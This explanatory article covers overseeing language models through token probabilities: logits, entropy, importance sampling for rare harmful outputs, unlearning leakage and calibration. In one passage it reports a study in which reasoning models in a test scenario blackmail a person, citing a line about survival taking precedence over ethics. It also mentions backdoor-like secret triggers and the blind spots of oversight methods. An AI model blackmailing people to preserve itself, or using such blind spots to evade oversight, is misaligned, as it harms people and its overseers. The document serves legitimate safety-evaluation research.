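# Overseeing language models through their output probabilities rather than their sampled text

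## What a language model computes before a word is chosen

A large language model is a neural network that takes text as input and computes, for every word or piece of a word in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. A much simpler procedure then picks one piece and adds it to the text, and the network runs again on the longer text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude produce all their answers this way. Developers, outside evaluators and regulators who check these systems mostly read the finished text. The probabilities are a second source of evidence, because they include the options that the procedure did not pick at each step. Researchers have used them to estimate how often a model will do something rare, to catch factual errors, to look for lies, and to find out whether someone has tampered with a model.

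### From text to probabilities

The pieces go by the name of tokens. A token may be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark, and a vocabulary typically holds tens of thousands of them or more. The network first turns the text so far into a long list of numbers, its hidden state. One matrix multiplication, which *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) writes out in compact form, then converts the hidden state into a score for each token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. A logit can be any real number, positive or negative, so the softmax function rescales the whole set into probabilities:

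$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, and $T$ is the temperature, a setting chosen by whoever runs the model. The exponential makes every value positive and keeps the tokens in the same order. Dividing by the sum makes the values add up to one, which gives the next-token distribution.

*Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), gives a toy example with a vocabulary of four words. After "So long and thanks for", the logits are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". At a temperature of 1, the softmax turns these into probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The probability of "all" rises to 0.59 at a temperature of 0.5 and to 0.95 at 0.1. At a temperature of 10, the four probabilities are almost equal, between 0.23 and 0.27.

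A decoding method then picks a token using these probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same input always yields the same text. Random sampling draws a token in proportion to its probability. According to Jurafsky and Martin, greedy text is generic and repetitive, while pure random sampling too often picks from the long tail of odd tokens, which are each unlikely but together quite common. In practice, operators lower the temperature or cut off the tail. Top-p sampling, for instance, draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to more than a threshold p. These settings change the text but not the logits. How often an answer appears therefore depends on both the model and the operator's settings.

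### Logprob, surprisal and entropy

Programs usually store the natural logarithm of a probability, its logprob. A token with probability 1 has a logprob of 0, and anything less likely has a negative one. Surprisal is the same number with the sign reversed, for the token that the text actually contains:

$$s = -\ln p(\text{token produced})$$

A token with probability 0.5 has a surprisal of 0.69, and one with probability 0.01 has a surprisal of 4.6. A model's initial training on large amounts of text lowers the average surprisal of the tokens in that text.

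Logprob and surprisal describe one token. Entropy describes the whole distribution, and it is the surprisal to expect on average if the next token comes from a random draw:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) use this definition in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* and note that entropy ranges from 0 to the logarithm of the vocabulary size. It is 0 when one token has all the probability and reaches its maximum when every token is equally likely. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the maximum is about 11.5 nats. Entropy is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural and in bits when it is base 2.

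Suppose two models each complete the sentence "The bridge is", and "safe" and "unsafe" are single tokens. The numbers here are invented, and "other" covers the rest of the vocabulary.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "safe" | 0.52 | 0.98 |
| Probability of "unsafe" | 0.44 | 0.01 |
| Probability of "other" | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Surprisal of "safe" (nats) | 0.65 | 0.02 |
| Logprob gap between "safe" and "unsafe" | 0.17 | 4.58 |
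| Entropy (nats) | 0.83 | 0.11 |

For model A, the entropy is the sum of 0.52 × 0.65, 0.44 × 0.82 and 0.04 × 3.22. Greedy decoding prints "The bridge is safe" for both models, so the text alone can't distinguish them. With random sampling at a temperature of 1, model A would print "unsafe" in about 44 runs out of 100 and model B in about one. For model A, "unsafe" is a near-miss alternative because it had substantial probability but greedy decoding did not choose it.

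OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023), a guide for programmers, gives a real example of such numbers. GPT-4o-mini classifies a headline about a tennis champion's debut with a symphony orchestra as "Art", with a probability of 97.23%, and "Sports" is second at 1.39%. Google's *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, a similar guide, suggests sending a case to a human if the logprobs of the top two tokens differ by less than a chosen margin. A margin of 1 would send model A's case to a human, but not model B's.

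Two tokens can be about equally likely even when the choice between them is unimportant. OpenAI's guide also has GPT-4o-mini finish the sentence "My least favorite TV show". The tokens "is" and "My" each have a probability of 49.25%, but "My" would just start the sentence again, so the choice is about the format of the reply. An equally even split between "safe" and "unsafe" would give the same entropy, so interpreting a high value requires looking at which tokens are likely.

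*Certain but not Probable?* (Toney-Wails and Wails, 2025) reports a result similar to the bridge example. GPT-4.1 and a DeepSeek model were each asked five times to roll a six-sided die. Both answered "4" every time, but the mean probability of that token was 0.96 for GPT-4.1 and 0.3 for DeepSeek. The second figure is a little suspect, since five draws at 0.3 would all come out as "4" only about once in four hundred tries, and five samples are few in any case. Still, the result illustrates how models can produce identical text with very different probabilities.

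### From one token to a whole response

An overseer usually cares about complete answers, and the distribution over those is a different object. The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the next-token probabilities along its path, each one computed with all the earlier tokens in place:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{k=1}^{n} p(y_k \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{k-1})$$

Products of token probabilities shrink quickly. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, give the example of fifty tokens with a probability of 0.8 each, whose product is about 0.000014. With enough tokens, a computer rounds the product to zero, which is one reason for working in logarithms. Logprobs are added rather than multiplied, and in this example they sum to −11.2. Long responses get low totals merely for being long, so people often compare the average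 logprob per token.

The two distributions can disagree about which answer is most likely. Suppose that after "safe", model A gives a full stop a probability of 0.5 and spreads the rest over continuations such as "for pedestrians only", while after "unsafe" it gives a full stop 0.9. Then "The bridge is safe." has a probability of 0.52 × 0.5 = 0.26, and "The bridge is unsafe." has a probability of 0.44 × 0.9 ≈ 0.40. The most likely complete answer is therefore "The bridge is unsafe.", but greedy decoding never produces it because it picks "safe", the more likely first token.

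Scoring one given response is easy. It is harder to find the probability that a response will have some property, such as calling the bridge dangerous in any wording, because that requires adding up the probabilities of all the responses that have it. "Unsafe", "not safe" and "about to collapse" begin with different tokens, and a vocabulary of 100,000 allows 10⁵⁰ strings of ten tokens. Someone who can score only complete responses faces the same difficulty in recovering a next-token probability. *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that they would have to sum over all possible continuations of each token.

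### What an overseer can see

How much of this an overseer gets depends on the access that the developer grants. The levels below use model A as the example.

| Access | What the overseer sees after "The bridge is" | What follows from it |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | "safe" | Nothing about alternatives from one run; rough frequencies from many |
| Logprob of the chosen token | "safe", −0.65 | Surprisal, and the probability of the whole response |
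| Top-k logprobs (here k = 2) | "safe" −0.65, "unsafe" −0.82 | Near-miss alternatives, and an approximate entropy |
| Full distribution | A probability for every token in the vocabulary | Exact entropy, and the probability of any token of interest |
| Middle-layer states | The network's internal numbers at each layer | Provisional predictions from partway through the network, by a method known as the logit lens |

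The step from the second row to the third matters because a logprob of −0.65 shows only that 48% of the probability went to other tokens, not whether it went to one rival or a thousand synonyms. Top-k logprobs settle most of that, but they omit the probability of tokens outside the top k. Toney-Wails and Wails assigned this remainder to an artificial "other" token, added to the twenty that the interfaces returned. This makes the entropy slightly too low because it treats many unlikely tokens as one.

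Policy writing uses coarser categories. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) borrowed three terms from software testing. Black-box access means queries and outputs only, white-box access means everything including the weights (the numbers learned in training), and grey-box access means anything in between. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) classify logprobs, logits, internal activations and permission to fine-tune the model on one's own data as grey-box access. An evaluator with "grey-box access" may therefore have twenty logprobs per token or most of the network's internal state.

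Anyone who holds a model's weights can compute its logprobs themselves. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) ranks access to weights as strictly stronger for this reason, and *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) treats the probabilities as easy to obtain for anyone working outside a chatbot or a vendor's interface. The logprobs don't have to be saved while the model is writing, because they can be computed from the finished text. The prediction at each position depends only on the tokens before it, which are all known by then, so the network can score a thousand-token answer in a single pass, even though writing it took a thousand successive steps. Training already works this way. Jurafsky and Martin describe how the model gets the true preceding text at each position instead of its own earlier guesses, a practice called teacher forcing.

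The text being scored can come from a person or a different model. But to reconstruct what a model originally computed, the overseer needs the same weights and the same complete input, including any hidden instructions the operator put before the user's question. Customers of the main commercial services don't have access to the weights, and most of those services no longer return logprobs.

### What the numbers are probabilities of

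Reading distributions is useful because a text is only one draw from them. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) show in *Thought Branches* how misleading a single draw can be. They studied models that write out their reasoning before they act, in a test scenario where some runs end with the model blackmailing a person. They took 20 such transcripts from each of four models and regenerated the rest of the text 100 times from each sentence. Some transcripts contained sentences like "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", which a reader would naturally take for the motive. Those sentences disappeared for good after one to four regenerations, and the runs without them ended in almost the same mix of outcomes. Sentences that laid out a plan had more influence.

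Macar and colleagues did all this by generating text repeatedly. They regard the full distribution over reasoning texts as infeasible to compute because there are too many paths. At a single position, logprobs make this sampling unnecessary. One reading of model A gives the 0.44 exactly, whereas a hundred sampled runs would estimate it to within about five percentage points. Charnock and colleagues give a similar reason for granting evaluators access to logprobs.

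What the 0.44 means depends on the prompt and on the model's training. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) argues that it is a category error to read such a figure as the model's estimate of the chance that the bridge is unsafe. Take a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. A model that continues ordinary text will give "heads" a probability that matches its share in similar training text. A model that tries to answer correctly should give "heads" a probability of 1, since that guess is right most often. Only a model that states the odds in its answer has any reason to produce the figure 60%. All three numbers can be correct for the same coin. Text is also a skewed record of the world. The paper cites a finding that language models lean towards describing bananas as green, presumably because people seldom mention that a banana is yellow.

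Toney-Wails and Wails found something similar when they told two models to flip a coin. Both put nearly all the probability on "heads", although both could explain the correct odds in conversation. Toney-Wails and Wails interpret the mismatch as a failure of calibration. On Wagner and Abend's account, models whose training rewards a single best answer should behave roughly this way.

Keeling and Street reach a similar conclusion from philosophy. A belief concerns a proposition, while these probabilities attach to tokens, so some rule has to connect the two. They test several rules on the question of whether David Fincher directed *Fight Club*. Taking the probability of "Yes" as the degree of belief leaves out "yes", "sure" and "absolutely". Adding those in still leaves some probability on irrelevant words such as "triangle", so the totals for yes and no do not sum to one. Dividing each by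 their combined total fixes this but leaves out "probably" and "unsure", which are also valid answers, and nobody knows how to combine 70% on "Yes" with 12% on "probably". The probabilities also change when the question is reworded without changing its meaning. Keeling and Street find it plausible, on inconclusive evidence, that language models have degrees of belief, but doubt that anyone can simply read them off the output.

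The same caution applies to inferring a model's intentions. A probability of 0.44 on "unsafe" could come from a model that has learned two common kinds of sentence about bridges or from one that someone trained to conceal a defect, and the number alone is not enough to tell which.

The probabilities can still be useful for oversight even if they don't represent beliefs. Keeling and Street themselves note that an engineer who only wants well-calibrated estimates doesn't need to ask whether they reflect any inner confidence. An inspector deciding which of a thousand reports to check by hand can use the probabilities if answers with a strong runner-up are wrong more often than answers without one.

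## Measuring rare behaviour from probabilities

Testers can estimate how often a model does something harmful by running it many times and counting, but rare behaviour takes more runs than most of them can manage. If a model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 responses, a tester who reads 1,000 responses will see no harmful answers about nine times out of ten, and needs to read about 30,000 for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. At the same rate, a service that sends out ten million responses would give about a thousand harmful answers. Estimating the rate accurately takes even more testing. The relative error of a count is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of cases, so an estimate good to within 10% needs about a hundred cases, or a million responses.

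OpenAI's deployment simulation counts misbehaviour in a very large number of sampled replies. Before releasing a model, OpenAI replays past ChatGPT conversations with it, and another model grades the new replies. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, used about 1.3 million conversations. When they checked GPT-5.4 after its release, a sample of about 700,000 replies could reveal new kinds of misbehaviour only if they occurred at least once in 35,000 replies. According to the company's summary, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the method can measure a behaviour only if it occurs at least once in 200,000 messages, and a million samples would probably miss a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations.

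### Reading the probability directly

When the behaviour is a single token at a known position, like "unsafe" in the bridge example, one pass gives its probability without sampling, and a value of 0.0001 is as easy to read as 0.44. The overseer needs access to that token's probability, which an interface that returns only the top twenty tokens may not provide if the token is that unlikely.

One pass can also score a longer string, as long as someone has chosen the string in advance. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, did this for 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each one they took a fixed sentence containing harmful instructions and computed the probability that a model would write exactly that sentence in reply to a given prompt. They describe the result as a proxy, since a model can give the same instructions in other words.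 If $B$ is the set of all harmful responses and $y^*$ is the chosen one, then

$$P(B \mid x) = \sum_{y \in B} p(y \mid x) \;\ge\; p(y^* \mid x)$$

The probability of one string is therefore only a lower bound on the probability of the behaviour. If 2,000 harmful wordings each have a probability of 1 in 20 million, the total is 1 in 10,000, which is 2,000 times the probability of any one of them. Nobody knows how many harmful wordings there are, so we can't tell how far the bound is below the total. A high probability for one string demonstrates a problem, but a low one doesn't rule a problem out.

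Jones and colleagues also measured the probability of one key word, given the words before it in the harmful sentence. These probabilities are larger, but they assume that the model has already written the start of the sentence. The measure is suitable when an attacker can write the beginning of the model's reply, but it does not bound how often the model would produce the instructions unaided.

An overseer can tighten the bound by following near-miss alternatives. *Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a model trained to forget certain facts. Greedy decoding always passes over "1", the first token of a forgotten answer, but once random sampling happens to pick it, the model gives very high probabilities to the tokens that complete the answer. An overseer who can see the alternatives and write the start of a reply can append the runner-up themselves and read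 the probabilities that follow, without waiting for sampling to pick it. If the runner-up has a probability of 0.0005 and the rest of the answer then has 0.9, the forgotten answer has a probability of at least 0.00045. Two hundred random samples would miss it about nine times out of ten. The overseer still has to recognise which of the many unlikely tokens is worth following.

### Importance sampling

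When a behaviour has too many wordings to list, statisticians' usual remedy is importance sampling. It draws samples from a different distribution, in which the rare event is common, and then corrects for the switch. Let $p$ be the model under test and $q$ a second model, called the proposal, that produces harmful responses more often. Let $h(y)$ be 1 if a judge labels response $y$ harmful, and 0 otherwise. The tester draws $k$ responses from $q$ and computes

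$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i \, h(y_i), \qquad w_i = \frac{p(y_i \mid x)}{q(y_i \mid x)}$$

If the proposal writes some harmful response 5,000 times as often as the model under test, that response counts for 1/5,000 of a case. Computing the weight requires logprobs from both models. The tester adds them up over the response, subtracts one total from the other and takes the exponential. On average the estimate is exactly right, because the $q$ in the denominator cancels the frequency with which $q$ produces each response:

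$$\sum_y q(y \mid x)\,\frac{p(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)}\,h(y) = \sum_y p(y \mid x)\,h(y) = P(B \mid x)$$

The cancellation fails for any harmful response that $p$ can produce and $q$ cannot, so the proposal must give every such response some probability.

Importance sampling can require far fewer samples than counting. Suppose the true rate is 1 in 10,000, half of the proposal's responses are harmful, and every harmful response has the same weight, 0.0002. Then 500 samples from the proposal give a relative error of about 4.5%. Counting would need five million samples to reach the same error.

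Real weights vary, and the variance of the estimate depends on how much:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{P}) = \frac{1}{k}\left(\sum_{y \in B} \frac{p(y \mid x)^2}{q(y \mid x)} - P(B \mid x)^2\right)$$

The estimate can be badly wrong when $q$ is far smaller than $p$ for some harmful response. Suppose the true rate is the same as before, but one wording accounts for half of it, with a probability of 0.00005, and the proposal gives that wording a probability of only 0.00000001. Its weight is then 5,000. Nearly every run of 500 samples will not include this wording and will give an estimate of about half the true rate. The very rare run that includes it will give an estimate of 10, which is impossible for a probability. The average over all runs is still correct, but a tester does only one run, and its estimate will probably look stable and be too low, which is the worse kind of error in safety testing.

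Long responses make this harder because the weight is a product over tokens. If the two models' probabilities differ by only 5% at each token, always in the same direction, the weight changes by a factor of about 17,000 over 200 tokens. The ideal proposal would produce only harmful responses, in the same proportions as the model under test. Every weight would then equal the true probability and the variance would be zero, but sampling from that distribution is generally infeasible.

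### An experiment with harmful requests

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, applied importance sampling to whole harmful answers. They used 313 requests from a public benchmark, StrongREJECT. One was for help with a deceptive email to get people's banking details. None of the requests used tricks to get around the model's safety training. Another language model, trained as a judge, decided which answers were harmful.

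One study began with counts from five open models, comparing a single greedy answer to each request with 10,000 random samples at a temperature of 1.

| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

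Errors by the judge could inflate the right-hand column. If the judge wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, those false alarms alone would mark 63% of the requests. The figure for Olmo-3-7B is only 17.9%, so the judge must make fewer false alarms than that on this model's answers. If it errs about equally often on all five models, false alarms account for at most 18 percentage points in any row.

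For the importance-sampling estimates, the proposal was a copy of the model under test, temporarily altered to refuse less often. A stronger alteration produces more harmful samples but moves the copy further from the original, which raises the variance. Angell and colleagues limited the mismatch by blending the two models' token probabilities and by letting the original model take over partway through a response. After that point, the two probabilities in the ratio are equal, so later tokens don't change the weight. They tuned these settings on a tenth of the requests and used one proposal per model for all requests.

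They took 1,000 samples per request from the proposal and compared the resulting estimate with the count from 10,000 ordinary samples. When plotted, most requests fell close to the line of exact agreement. Measured by the average log ratio between estimate and count, importance sampling approached the count with fewer samples than ordinary sampling. They claim that it needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples overall, and that 500 are enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. They present the errors only as plots, so the size of a typical error at that rate is hard to state.

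The comparison is also weakest at that rate. If harm occurs once in 10,000 responses, the 10,000-sample count contains one case on average. When it contains exactly one, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 1,800. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that the count is less reliable for the rarest cases, and they left out requests where it found nothing. Estimates well below 1 in 10,000, such as their figure of 5 in a trillion for Phi-4, are therefore unchecked. The agreement is good evidence for rates of 1 in 1,000 and above, and suggestive for 1 in 10,000.

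They repeated the exercise for milder faults on two of the models, using 20 leading questions to test for flattery and 20 to test for invented facts. One question was about the mating habits of a fictitious tree octopus. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as counting at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for flattery, the rarer fault.

Making the altered copy requires the model's weights, so for now the method is limited to developers and testers of open models. Angell and colleagues suggest that future versions might need only the output probabilities and the ability to write the start of a reply. They did not test models that reason at length before answering. The same formula applies to those models, but the importance weight is then a product over the reasoning as well as the answer, so its variance can be larger.

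### Greedy decoding and forgotten knowledge

The table above also shows that a greedy test can miss a harmful answer whether its probability is 1 in 10,000 or 20%. Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, compared greedy answers with 1,024 random responses to the same query. On harmful requests from another benchmark, JailbreakBench, the random responses were more toxic on average than the greedy answer for all three models tested.

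Most of their work concerns unlearning, which means training a model to forget particular information, such as private data or copyrighted text. One model they tested had been trained to forget the Harry Potter books. Its greedy answers suggested that the knowledge was gone, but random samples still contained correct answers. For 38% of the questions, the upper bound on the probability of a leak was above 10%. They also found pairs of unlearning methods that leaked equal amounts of information in greedy answers but very different amounts in random samples.

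These upper bounds come from standard statistics and hold for any output distribution, but they can't show that a behaviour is extremely rare. If none of 1,024 responses leaks, the 95% upper bound on the probability of a leak is still about 0.3%. When the score is graded, such as how much of a text reappears, the corresponding bound never falls below 3.8% with that many samples. Greedy decoding sometimes gives an accurate average. For two unlearning methods, Scholten and colleagues found that the greedy score matched the mean score of the random responses and missed only the spread around it.

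Reisizadeh and colleagues measure how the risk grows when someone asks repeatedly. Their metric, leak@k, is the expected score of the most revealing response among $k$ tries. For a yes-or-no score, they generate $n$ responses, count the number $c$ that leak, and compute the chance that a random selection of $k$ includes at least one of them:

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

If 2 of 200 responses leak the answer, the estimated chance of at least one leak is 1% for a single try and 87% for 128 tries. This method was applied to models trained to forget facts about fictitious authors. A score of 1 would mean that, for every question, at least one response revealed the answer.

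| Model | One try | 128 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.288 | 0.886 |
| Unlearned with GradDiff | 0.261 | 0.835 |
| Unlearned with NPO | 0.206 | 0.745 |
| Unlearned with BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.552 |
| Unlearned with RULE-GradDiff, the authors' own method | 0.001 | 0.041 |
| Retrained without the facts | 0.169 | 0.622 |

Reisizadeh and colleagues' conclusion that nearly all existing methods fail to remove the knowledge is too strong, given the last row. The retrained model never saw the facts, yet it scored 0.622 over 128 tries, presumably by guessing. In a separate test on news articles, a model retrained without the relevant article was asked which number replaced bus route 666 to the Polish town of Hel, and it gave the right answer, 669, in at least one of 64 samples. Methods should therefore be compared with the retrained model. By that standard, NPO leaves some knowledge behind,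 while BLUR-NPO shows no more than the retrained model does. RULE-GradDiff scores far below the retrained model, so it appears to suppress even lucky guesses.

The same caution applies to any alternative the model nearly chose. A 1% probability on a name the model was supposed to have forgotten is evidence of retained knowledge only if a model without that knowledge would give the name a much lower probability.

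The operator's sampling settings also affect leakage. With top-p at 0.2, leakage barely rose with more tries, even at a temperature of 1, but with top-p at 1 it rose clearly even at a temperature of 0.2. A top-p of 0.2 leaves only the most likely token whenever its probability exceeds 20%, so decoding is nearly greedy. A test at such settings would miss knowledge that reappears when someone changes them. Scholten and colleagues' remedy, training that narrows the distribution on forgotten questions, scored 0.764 over 128 tries in this comparison, slightly worse than NPO without it.

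### Rare draws and rare prompts

The discussion so far has covered the answers a model might give to a fixed prompt, but a behaviour can also be rare because few prompts cause it. Suppose one model misbehaves with a probability of 1 in 10,000 on every prompt, while another always misbehaves on one prompt in 10,000 and never on the others, so that their overall rates are identical. A good estimate on any single prompt reveals the first model's problem, but the second model's probabilities on an ordinary prompt may show nothing, and the difficulty is to find the prompts that cause the misbehaviour.

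Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of their requests 25 times each, without trying to make the new versions more effective. The estimated probability of harm often changed by several orders of magnitude. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, it went from 0.02% to 45% for Qwen2.5-7B. Ordinary sampling confirmed the pattern. In 100 samples per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 11% of the requests in their original wording and to 61% in the wording with the highest estimate. A low probability of harm on one prompt is therefore poor evidence that the probability is low on rewordings of it.

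Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, introduced the version of the problem in which only the prompt varies. They used greedy decoding, so each prompt had one outcome, and asked how often a random prompt would make the model output a chosen token. Their models were tiny, with one, two or four layers, and their prompts were random strings of tokens from eight distributions, such as Spanish text or Python code. They found the true rates by running about 4.3 billion prompts, and chose target tokens with rates between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. They limited each estimation method to computation equivalent to 65,536 runs, in which plain counting would almost always find no instances of the target token.

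Even when the target token never has the highest logit, the logits show how close it came. Two of Wu and Hilton's methods used importance sampling over prompts, favouring those that raised the target's logit. Another, which they call activation extrapolation, split the network's final hidden state into two uncorrelated parts. It then treated the parts as independent and recombined them across prompts to imitate billions of samples, without searching for prompts that produced the target. Importance sampling was the most accurate, followed by this recombination method. A cruder extrapolation, which fitted a bell curve to the gap between the target's logit and the highest one, was barely more accurate than a constant guess.

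Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolation because importance sampling has to find at least one prompt that triggers the behaviour. Their example is a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a function designed so that nobody can find an input that produces a chosen output. Search would fail, but one could easily estimate the probability of any given output by treating the outputs as random. A model that misbehaves only on a secret signal would pose a similar search problem. Their experiments are far from that case, because they use prompts made of independent random tokens, unlike real prompts, and measure the probability of a single output token, which a filter could easily block.

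Jones and colleagues extrapolate across prompts in a more realistic setting. They compute a probability of harm for each test prompt, including those whose sampled answers were all safe, and fit a curve to the ten highest values to predict the highest value among many more prompts. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten. Most of these tests used the probability of a fixed sentence or key word as a proxy for harm, so they mainly show that the proxy is predictable. Angell and colleagues suggest fitting the curve to their own estimates instead.

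An overseer without access to probabilities can estimate rare behaviour across prompts from text alone, using the RareTrap method from *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026). RareTrap uses a small open model's vocabulary to turn random numbers into 40-token prompts. It sends 1,000 of these to the model under test and keeps the 100 that led to the most extreme responses. It then varies those prompts to get 900 more whose responses are at least as extreme, and repeats the selection until enough responses pass a set threshold. Each round of selection keeps a tenth of the prompts, so the final estimate is the share of responses that pass the threshold at the end, multiplied by one tenth for each round.

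Eshra and colleagues tested ten open models for two faults, extremely long answers and endless repetition, and two commercial models from early 2026 for long answers alone. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at its high reasoning setting, the successive cut-offs were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens before the final threshold of 20,000. Using 3,700 queries, they estimated a probability of about 1 in 3,000. Plain counting with the same number of queries would have found about one case. The paper's headline figure of 200 queries applies only where at least a tenth of the prompts triggered the fault, and rarer cases took 1,900 to 3,700. They also counted directly in four configurations, where the average estimates agreed with the counts. They do not claim that the estimates are accurate for much rarer events.

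RareTrap needs a graded score. Length provides one, but a tester who can only label each answer "harmful" or "harmless" cannot tell which harmless answers came closest to being harmful. Logprobs can provide a graded score, which is how Wu and Hilton used logits. The results also depend on the prompts. Replacing the small model that generates them changed some estimates by a factor of up to 100, and Eshra and colleagues warn that their figures do not estimate how often a fault would occur in actual use.

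They contrast their approach with OpenAI's deployment simulation, which uses realistic conversations but measures events less precisely the rarer they are. Williams and colleagues acknowledge the same limit. They propose choosing conversations where misbehaviour is more likely and then correcting for the bias, and cite Wu and Hilton, Jones and colleagues, and Angell and colleagues as examples of how to do this. This would apply importance sampling to realistic prompts, but they had not yet tried it. They add that even this would miss failures that depend on new abilities or tools if nothing in the old conversations brings them out.

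## Whether a model's probabilities and its stated confidence match its accuracy

A model's probabilities show what it is likely to write. Finding out whether they also predict how often the model is correct requires comparing its answers with the facts.

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 90% of the answers it gives with a confidence of 0.9 are right. The confidence can be a computed probability or a number that the model writes in its reply, such as "90% sure". If a model gives 100 answers with a confidence of 0.9 and only 70 are right, its confidence on those answers is 0.2 too high.

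Expected calibration error (ECE) averages such gaps. The researcher sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and weights it by the bin's share of the answers:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\lvert \text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b \rvert$$

If the same model also gives 100 answers with a confidence of 0.6 and 65 of them are right, the second gap is 0.05 and the ECE is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.125. The model is overconfident in the first bin and underconfident in the second, but the two errors don't cancel because ECE uses the absolute value of each gap. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) uses ten bins of equal width, while other papers put equal numbers of answers in each bin, so ECE figures from different papers are only roughly comparable.

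A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence is no help in finding its errors. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) gives the example of a model that attaches a confidence of 0.6 to every answer and is right 60% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but an overseer can't use its confidence to pick out the wrong 40%. AUROC measures how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones, as the chance that a random correct answer gets a higher confidence than a random wrong one. Guessing would score 0.5. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71 that got 25% of its answers wrong. Discarding low-confidence answers until only 5% of the rest were wrong also discarded 52% of the correct ones. At an AUROC of 0.85, about 28% of the correct answers would still be lost, and published values for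 factual questions mostly lie between 0.70 and 0.85. If an overseer sent the low-confidence answers to a human instead of discarding them, the human would spend time checking those same correct answers.

### Asking a model to judge its own answer

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly et al., 2022) measured calibration in Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters. The paper first used multiple-choice questions with lettered options, so that a single token identified each answer. The largest models were well calibrated in this format, even on questions designed around common misconceptions. Replacing one option with "none of the above" made accuracy and calibration much worse.

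Most real questions come without options, so Kadavath and colleagues turned open questions into true-or-false ones. The resulting measure, P(True), takes three steps:

1. The model receives a question, such as who the first president of the United States was, and writes an answer.
2. A new prompt repeats the question, presents the answer as a "proposed answer", and asks whether it is (A) True or (B) False.
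3. The researcher reads the probability of "(A)" as the model's reply. This is P(True).

Every wording of an answer leads to the same two options, so the probability no longer depends on how many ways the answer can be phrased.

P(True) was poorly calibrated without examples in the prompt, mostly staying near 0.5, but calibration became reasonable with 20 solved examples. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them also helped, mainly on questions with short answers. Answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were then right substantially more often than the average answer. The models were worse at judging their own answers than options written by people, and models of every size were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when a smaller model had written them, so self-assessment is weakest on errors that look plausible to the model that made them.

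Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict, from the question alone, whether they would answer it correctly. Models trained on trivia did this with an AUROC of 0.86 on new trivia questions but only 0.61 on a story-completion task. Adding that task and two others to the training raised the story-completion AUROC to 0.85. A confidence measure that works on one kind of question may therefore need to be tested again on other kinds.

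### A token's probability is not a claim's probability

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model can answer "What is the capital of France?" with "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". Suppose these have probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.15, and "Lyon" has the remaining 0.05. The three correct answers make the same claim, so that claim has a probability of 0.95, although the most likely response has a probability of only 0.50.

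Entropy mixes the two kinds of uncertainty in the same way. The entropy of a response is the entropy of the claim plus the average entropy of the wording once the claim is fixed:

$$H(\text{response}) = H(\text{claim}) + H(\text{wording} \mid \text{claim})$$

In the Paris example, the total entropy is 1.14 nats, and more than four fifths of it (0.94 nats) comes from phrasing. The remaining 0.20 nats is called semantic entropy, which researchers use to detect errors.

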